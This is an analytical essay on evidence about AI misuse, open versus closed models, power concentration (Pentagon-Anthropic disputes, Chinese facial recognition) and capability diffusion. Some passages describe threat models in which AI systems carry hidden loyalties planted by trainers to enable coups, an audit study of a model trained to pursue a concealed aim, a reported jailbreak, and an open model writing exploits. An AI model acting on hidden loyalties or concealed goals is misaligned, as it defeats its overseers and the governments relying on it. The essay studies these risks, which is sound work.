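In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, had sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently. Three in five models failed. Open-weight and closed models did about equally well, except that every model stripped of its safeguards failed.

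As CBS News notes, the group's test shows only whether a model supplies an answer, not whether anyone could use that answer to carry out an attack. A model might fail the test by giving an answer that is wrong or available in any library. The Active Site trial showed that a fluent answer can be far from enough for success in a laboratory.

Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This finding deserves some weight because the organisation campaigns for stronger safeguards and had no obvious motive to play the problem down. Its founder, Adam Hadley, told CBS News that the danger had "already happened" and that nobody had noticed. His evidence is that many open models will now answer dangerous questions, but this does not show that terrorists have asked them. The finding is also compatible with GNET's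 account, which relies partly on earlier work by Tech Against Terrorism, because a terrorist group can urge its followers to use AI without leaving any sign that they used a particular model or that it helped.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that people died because chatbots helped groups linked to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. This is weak evidence, because the entry's summary was written by an AI system, names no attack and gives no death toll. As of December 2026, no public investigation appears to have shown that a mass-casualty attack would have failed or killed far fewer people without AI's help.

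### Why downloaded models rarely appear in the record

RUSI notes that most documented criminal activity has used closed models. Criminals may prefer these models because they are usually the most capable. Misuse of closed models may also be documented more often because it is easier to detect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could find its biological cases partly because the requests passed through its own systems. The developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor its users this way.

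Differences in detection could greatly distort the public record. Suppose criminals carry out 100 operations with closed models and 100 with downloaded open models. If companies detect half of the first group, and police or security firms trace only one of the second group to an open model, the public record will contain 50 cases involving closed models and one involving an open model. A reader might conclude that closed models are 50 times as dangerous, even though criminals misused both equally often.

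In several of its cases, Anthropic could see only part of the activity. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform uses an AI model on local machines, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but not switch the platform off. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences ran a second model on a private network, where Anthropic could not monitor it.

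Companies miss misuse of closed models too. Someone who uses a stolen access code looks like its rightful owner, and some corporate services keep no record of requests. Companies also tend to lose track of an operation once the user takes the results elsewhere. Anthropic says it can watch people prepare propaganda campaigns but must rely on outside researchers to follow them afterwards.

The gaps weaken one possible defence of open release, that downloaded models must be fairly safe because so few cases of misuse have come to light. Suppose ten terrorist cells were using downloaded models and outsiders had a 5 per cent chance of discovering each one. There would be a 60 per cent chance that outsiders had discovered none of them. With 100 cells, that chance would fall below 1 per cent. On those assumptions, the lack of known cases counts against widespread use by terrorists but is only weak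 evidence against use by a few, and a few would be enough for premise 2.

Advocates of restriction can't fill the gap in evidence with hypothetical cases either. Nearly all the misuse in the company reports took place on closed models, despite filters, account checks and bans on whole countries. This misuse shows that closed access fails quite often, and a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented it. Closed access did let Anthropic respond by banning accounts, warning some victims and passing information to governments. The effect of a ban can be short-lived, as the chikungunya platform returned within days, but the same filters had at least kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models.

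The reporting bias applies much less to mass deaths than to misuse in general. A plague or mass poisoning would be obvious whichever model the attacker had used, and investigators would probably search the attacker's computers. The lack of any known AI-assisted catastrophe is therefore better evidence than the lack of reports of misused downloaded models. But the record is short, and the most capable downloadable models are the newest.

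Critics of concentrated control can also cite these records, because the monitoring that makes closed models easier to police gives a few private firms an unusual view of what others are doing. Anthropic found its cases by examining what its users wrote, and in the process learned about unpublished research, government projects and the plans of people it had no reason to accuse of anything. The company says AI providers will gain insight into threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

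## Evidence on abuse of concentrated control over AI

The companies that watch for misuse can decide who gets which capabilities, and governments can give orders to the companies. According to Premise 5, laws and institutions can keep this power in check. Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government, so the case for expecting the worst abuses is theoretical. The evidence on lesser abuses is better, and includes a statistical study of protest in China. Two clashes in 2026 between Anthropic and the American government also showed the extent of each side's power.

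### How a small group could seize power

Coups have usually needed soldiers to follow the plotters' orders, officials to keep the ministries running, and most of the army to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy.

A president or general could replace soldiers with machines that obey only him, so that no soldier could refuse an illegal order. He might not need many machines, since outside mature democracies a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. In mature democracies, coups almost never happen, according to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

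The people who train an AI system could also make it secretly loyal to them, even though it behaves normally in every test. If an army then adopted that system, or a later one that it had helped to build, those people could turn it against the government that bought it.

The third danger is exclusive access. A few officials or company executives might have an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use it to gain power step by step. Restricting access could make this worse. Hadshar expects that if capabilities become more dangerous, very few people may have access to the best capabilities.

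These mechanisms are plausible, but they depend on things that may not happen. Armed forces would have to entrust weapons to AI without adequate safeguards, or one group's AI would have to be much better than everyone else's. Hadshar concedes that the military scenarios may sound far-fetched, and that strong competition could give many groups equally good AI. But she argues that a conflict between great powers could rush armies into using AI, and that even rigorous tests might miss a hidden loyalty.

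Davidson and his co-authors propose that companies enforce a ban on using their systems for coups, audit those systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several other parties. They propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A system that refused unlawful orders would restore the check that human soldiers used to provide. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company to build hidden loyalties into the whole army's systems. Sharing a model with ten courts, legislative committees and watchdogs adds far less proliferation risk than giving it to ten million people. Hadshar thinks audits and better internal security are fairly practical, but warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient,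 which is the main weakness of all these measures.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps rulers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines police purchases of facial recognition there. It combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of nearly 3 million purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of those contracts were between public security agencies and firms that make facial-recognition AI.

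Local police bought more of this AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police had bought only slightly more just before the unrest, which suggests they were reacting to it.

It is harder to establish whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people in a particular place protest too. If the software works, weather that favours unrest should increase it less where the police already own more facial recognition.

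The data fit this prediction. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition cut the extra incidents in favourable weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras.

AI bought by public bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference to unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run places buy more technology and also have less unrest. But the police did not buy AI at random, and the main estimate is imprecise. In the simplest analysis it isn't statistically significant at the usual level, though it is once Beraja and colleagues control for population. They also caution that their findings don't mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

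A later study had similar results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, compares the locations of 136,330 protests with those of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone suppressed protests only within about 200 metres and made no reliable difference to a city's total. The researchers think people avoid protesting in front of a camera, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. Their result is a correlation and could have other causes, but Beraja and colleagues also found that cameras without facial recognition did not suppress unrest.

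Two further findings in *AI-tocracy* bear on how long such control could last. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. This is a small, early example of AI replacing people a ruler depends on, such as patrol officers, who can choose to ignore a neighbour at a protest. The purchases also improved the technology. Firms that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country therefore helped pay for products that governments elsewhere could buy.

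### An arrest in the Moscow metro

A Russian case shows how a government can use the same technology against one person. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

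Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin couldn't prove directly that they had used it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred from the circumstances that they had, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By the time of the judgment, almost four years after his arrest, Russia had left the European human rights convention and passed a law against carrying out the court's newer judgments.

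### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest dispute in the United States has been over uses of AI that the government wanted and a company refused. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and the negotiations failed.

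In February 2026 President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The designation lets the Defence Department remove Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal grounds.

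Courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held one unlawful. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and that they had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an ABC News report, quotes her. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

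Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but thought its motives were irrelevant to whether it was a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not apply to "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

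Both sides were worried about concentrated control. Anthropic feared what a government might do to its own citizens, and the department feared that a private company could decide what the armed forces were able to do. The department's fear has some basis, because a supplier that can alter a model has power over any army that depends on it. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme version of this danger, in which a model has a hidden loyalty. Henderson was right to treat openness as important, because an army can respond to an announced restriction by buying from someone else, but it can't guard against a loyalty it doesn't know about.

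The majority's decision also weakens a safeguard that Davidson and his co-authors propose. They want AI companies to set and enforce limits on what powerful customers can do, but the Pentagon can now treat such limits as grounds for excluding the company that sets them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security and used its powers over exports, according to the statement.

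Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the US directive. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days.

Anthropic did not say which department sent the directive. *Anthropic · Ticker* (2026), a news page run by the software vendor Inosoft, attributes it to the Department of Commerce. The page is a weak source, but the attribution fits the department's usual role, since it administers most American export controls on commercial technology.

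The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The company said that the government's evidence was verbal and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases by the leading developers.

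This is Anthropic's account, and the company has an interest in calling its product safe. Officials may have known something they didn't tell Anthropic. Even so, a letter without detailed reasons was enough to take the product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

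The order could work only because Fable 5 was a closed model. The company removed the model on the day it received the order, which would have been a strong argument for closed access if the jailbreak had been serious. But a government could use the same power to punish a company or take a useful tool away from its critics. Four months earlier, this government had publicly accused the same company of endangering national security. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and did not allege retaliation, but officials gave so few reasons that outsiders can't tell whether it was a misunderstanding or retaliation.

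### Patel's objection to vague terms

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in April 2026 that vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" give a future government a tool of control. Lawmakers may have engineered plagues in mind when they put such a term in a safety law, but later officials will decide what it covers. An official who wanted to punish a company could, for example, call its model a catastrophic risk for answering questions about how to organise a general strike.

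The Pentagon ruling gives this argument some support. Two of the three judges accepted that "supply chain risk," which sounds like a term for sabotage or foreign spying, could cover a company that openly limits the use of its own product.

One reply is to write narrower laws, as Amodei proposes with his four areas. In its June statement, Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Precise terms would give courts clearer standards to apply. But someone would still have to judge how much cyberattack capability is too much, and the evidence might be secret.

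A stronger reply is that governments already have vague powers. American officials used export law to force the withdrawal of a leading model, without a new safety statute. A statute that required published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal could leave them with less discretion than they have now. But it would also have to stop them from using the older powers for the same purpose, and new laws often leave old ones in place. Patel's objection is therefore a good reason to reject a vague safety law, but a much weaker reason to reject a precise one that replaces vaguer powers.

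### What safety rules add to existing power

Chinese and Russian police used AI against protesters without needing to restrict others' access to it. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition, so the Chinese state had no monopoly on the technology. Its advantage came from controlling the police and the identity records, and protesters with the same software would still have lacked the power to make arrests. This weakens Howard's argument that wide access protects people from the powerful, at least for surveillance, where AI is most useful to whoever already controls a police force.

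The American disputes also involved powers that governments had before anyone proposed licensing AI. Any large buyer can refuse a supplier's terms, and the United States has long controlled exports of sensitive technology. Rejecting every proposed safety rule or publishing all future models would leave these powers in place, although no government could withdraw a published model that people had already downloaded.

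Some safety rules would nevertheless concentrate power further. Officials at a licensing agency might block a company's models for political ends, and a rule that kept dangerous capabilities from the public would create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. The events of 2026 can't show how much either kind of rule would raise the chance of serious abuse, because officials were using older powers.

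Other safety rules would reduce that power. Mandatory audits for hidden loyalties would make it harder for a company's leaders to plant them in its models. Reports on the models a company uses internally would show outsiders how far ahead it was, and protection for whistle-blowers would help employees expose a plot. None of these rules would take anything away from ordinary users. Critics are right to be suspicious of limits on who may have a model, but they have much less reason to oppose these rules, which govern what its holders may do with it.

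### How well the checks have worked

American courts have only partly restrained the government. Judge Lin ruled against it on one designation, and the later decision does not bar Anthropic's products from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat. But the Defense Department kept its own ban on different legal grounds. A government with several legal powers can lose in one court and still get most of what it wants if another power remains available.

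Courts are also slow. Judge Lin's decision came about six months after the designation, when the department had already begun to remove Claude. The suspension of Fable 5 began and ended before either court gave its final decision on the earlier dispute. A suspension might ruin a company that depends on a single model, even if the company could later overturn it. In Russia, a judgment against the police had no effect once the government decided to ignore the court.

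Independent companies are another check. Anthropic lost military business for refusing terms it thought could permit mass surveillance, but it continued to operate. In an autocracy, a company could hardly have sued the defence ministry and won. But one company's refusal can't stop a government that can buy a similar model from a more willing supplier. Buying from several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, as Davidson and his co-authors intend, but it makes each company's objections easier to ignore.

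One group can control AI in practice even when authority is formally divided. Hadshar imagines a council of nine that directs all American AI development in the 2030s. One company has only three of the seats, but it also supplies the council's AI advisers. Its systems come to draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what information reaches the other members. The company's executives get the decisions they want without seizing power. The scenario is invented, but it shows why people who are supposed to check one another need separate sources of advice.

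Audits for hidden loyalties have had one encouraging test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. An outside auditor with only an ordinary customer's access would be in the fourth team's position, and a company that had deliberately planted a loyalty would have a strong incentive to limit auditors to that access.

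## Measurements: how fast dangerous capabilities spread

Premise 4 is that restriction can keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. Hardly anyone thinks it could do so forever, so the practical questions are how long it can keep them out of attackers' hands and whether defenders can prepare in that time.

### Why costs fall while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. If a developer invests i dollars, hardware turns the money into f<sub>h</sub>(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

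p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This has two consequences. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model, so the largest developers move further ahead while others reach the level those developers held before (the performance effect).

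How soon an actor can gain access to a dangerous capability depends on how fast its cost falls. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. If a model with a dangerous capability costs C dollars to train today and that cost falls by a factor of k each year, an actor who can spend B dollars can afford it after log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(k) years. For a model that costs $1 billion today, the waiting times are as follows.

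| Actor | Budget | Wait if the cost falls fourfold a year | Wait if the cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $1 billion | None | None |
| Large company | $60 million | 2 years | 4 years |
| Research group | $1 million | 5 years | 10 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 10 years | 20 years |

After five years at the faster rate, the leading developer's $1 billion would buy a model that would have cost about $1 trillion at the start. A lead of that size helps where defenders compete directly with attackers, as in network security. It helps less if the earlier level of capability was already enough to cause mass harm. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

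The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets new methods at the same time, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. In reality, leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. Published models narrow that lead, because anyone can download them, even if they could not have afforded to train them.

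### The measured lag

Dangerous capabilities now spread faster, within months, because some developers publish their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the capability lag with an index that combines many tests into one score. Britain's AISI compares open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined one model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent figure, from October 2026, appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

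| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
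| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies. The lag is measured in months in all the figures, but they show no clear trend. AISI's range is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it found for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly.

Small differences in score mean little because the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, with a range of about 151 to 161. The ranges overlap, so Epoch can't be sure which model is better.

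The measured lag also depends on the test, and public tests can make it look shorter than it is. When CAISI tested the models on a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or the public test may be too easy to separate strong models.

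The upper end of AISI's range comes from The Last Ones, the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities. The results also don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

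Evidence on biology is scarcer. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best closed models in both cyber and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model reportedly refused none of SaferAI's requests. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, though none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of this measures how well a person using the model would do in a laboratory, where models that scored well on tests gave beginners little help in 2025.

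These figures also measure how fast capabilities spread when no general restriction stops Chinese companies from publishing their models, so they can't prove that every restriction would fail. An American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing its own. A ban that China also enforced could lengthen the lag towards the waiting times in the cost example, which are years for all but the largest companies.

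### How distillation shortens the lag

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher very many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts the student until it gives similar answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights and avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into making the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission.

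The computation needed to train a model of a given capability seems to fall too slowly to fully explain a lag of a few months. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and scored 148.2 in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier, with about eleven times as many operations. If the operations needed fell fourfold a year, an elevenfold reduction would take about 21 months. Distillation could account for some of the difference, but so could published research, and Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training operations speculative.

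Direct evidence of distillation is hard to get because the student model's developer has good reason not to disclose it. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They didn't prove it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios.

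AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may be the reason. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a developer that trains on their answers would collect few examples of that skill. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities through distillation, and those capabilities should lag longer than general ability does. Epoch's figures fit this, with a lag of 6–7 months for cyber and four months for general ability, though they come from different models and dates.

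Developers also can't copy a model through distillation until they have access to it. Tiered access therefore delays distillation, but the exclusive access it creates could help a small group seize power.

### Toner's case for adaptation

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, thinks relying on keeping capabilities rare is a mistake. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that each capability gets cheaper after it first appears, so governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to contain it. She calls the time before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants societies to use it to make themselves harder to harm.

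The measurements support her first point, since restrictions on American companies have delayed the spread of dangerous capabilities by months at best. But the same measurements make her proposal look difficult, because adaptation works only if defenders finish before those capabilities spread.

In cybersecurity, defenders can find and fix flaws quickly, but getting everyone to install the fixes takes much longer. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry malware used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. AI now makes that delay more dangerous. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive the finished update, so an attacker can study a change to find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight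 model, had used such changes to write working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Papadatos told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each argument holds for some defenders, since a lag of four to seven months may be enough for a browser maker or a large bank but is too short for hospitals and factories that run old equipment.

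Biological defence is slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. Vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Defenders also can't use a lag of a few months to start on a vaccine, because they don't know which pathogen an attacker would choose. They could use the time for general precautions, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks, but improving ventilation in most buildings would take years.

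Toner can reply that defenders don't have to wait for the capability to appear. Masks and clean air would help against natural outbreaks too, and governments could have begun work on them long before any model was good at virology. This is the best argument for adaptation because it doesn't depend on the lag. But governments didn't necessarily start early, and extra months are useful for the work that is still unfinished.

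The earlier example gives a rough idea of that value. Once the capability has spread, there is a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, or 50,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the lag is four months and an adequate defence takes twelve, which leaves people exposed for eight. A restriction that delays the spread by six months would cut the exposure to two months and prevent about 25,000 expected deaths. If no defence ever came, the delay would prevent the same number, but the yearly risk would then continue indefinitely. Delay is therefore most useful when defenders have a plan they can complete, which also allows the restriction to end sooner.

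### Buterin's defences and mandatory diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also puts defence first, partly because he distrusts concentrated power. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, air filtration and more secure software. He called this "d/acc", where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic".

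In a later essay, *Balance of Power*, he argues for mandatory diffusion, meaning rules that force powerful organisations to share technology or know-how. His examples include the European Union's requirement for a common charging port and American efforts to ban agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Someone worried about concentration might want such rules because of the access effect. Falling costs give everyone else the leaders' old capabilities while the leaders develop better ones, so waiting does not close the gap.

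Mandatory diffusion of the most capable models' weights would reduce the lag to almost nothing. That could be tolerable for capabilities that defenders can counter within weeks, but it would be reckless for a capability that helped people make pathogens, because the weights would spread in a day and the defences Buterin wants take years to build. His two proposals are compatible only if the defences come first. The milder forms of diffusion he mentions, such as letting employees change jobs, spread power among companies without giving every user a finished capability.

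Buterin's *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) discusses a possible last resort in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The time gained would be several times the measured lag, but someone would need the power to impose the cut.

### Controlling chips and the largest developers

Other writers think early control can still keep the worst capabilities rare. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will usually reach dangerous capabilities first, so governments should require them to test for these capabilities and report them. The warning would give defenders more time, and the developers could use their better models to help. If a capability strongly favoured attack, governments might have to stop its spread entirely, and Pilz and colleagues want them to prepare for this before such a capability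 appears. Sastry and colleagues' proposals for tracking chips would serve the same purpose.

Overseeing developers has an advantage over tracking down copies of their models, because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model and a government can act while the weights are still on their servers. But Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not discover a dangerous capability until the model is widely available. Small biological models such as AlphaFold 2 would also fall outside this oversight.

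Chip controls also do little once somebody publishes a model, because running one is much cheaper than training it. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Training may become cheap too. If the trend Kembery cites continues, by 2029 training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. He concludes that regulators who look only for huge data centres will miss a growing number of small, hidden or jointly trained models.

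Early control therefore depends on the developers who publish model weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders little time, and users can remove many safeguards after downloading the model. Still, the delay shows that a leading open-weight developer accepts some limits on publication. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web. Without rules that cover the leading open-weight developers, controls on closed developers can give more warning but can't stop a capability from spreading widely.

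### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer could also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on questions about such threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

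The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on biological-threat text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards. This is a large improvement on trained refusals, which users can easily remove.

However, filtering loses much of its protection if a user supplies the relevant papers or connects the model to a search engine, because the model can still use dangerous information it is given. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The tests measured knowledge, not success in a laboratory.

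Missing capabilities may be easier to restore in specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. In 2025 James Black and colleagues trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it gained some of the missing predictive ability.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cyber, because a developer can remove texts about dangerous pathogens and keep most of biology, whereas skill at breaking into software grows out of skill at writing it. Filtering also works only if every leading open-weight developer does it, since attackers need just one good unfiltered model. Unlike most restrictions, it requires no surveillance of users and leaves them nearly all of the model's ordinary abilities. For biology, a published model that lacks the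 most dangerous knowledge could give defenders more time than the general lag suggests, without giving a company or an agency control over who may use it.

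## Case studies: restricting law-abiding users to stop rare misuse

Leaving hazardous text out of a model's training data takes little away from ordinary users. Most other restrictions take away more, and almost none of the people they affect would have hurt anybody. Governments have previously restricted pathogens, explosives and encryption in this way, and in 2026 AI companies imposed restrictions of their own.

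### When a few dangerous people justify limits on everyone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a government could rightly ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder, but people also buy them for innocent purposes. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, he thought, would always make poisons more expensive for these buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred that sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would inconvenience honest buyers only slightly while creating a record that could help identify a poisoner.

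Mill's example contains most of the tests that people still apply. The harm has to be large or likely enough to matter. The limit has to be effective, because one that attackers can easily evade burdens honest people for nothing. The government should choose the least restrictive means, so a ban is wrong if a register would work nearly as well. Who bears the burden also matters, since a limit can inconvenience everyone slightly or ruin a few people. European courts apply similar tests, which they call proportionality.

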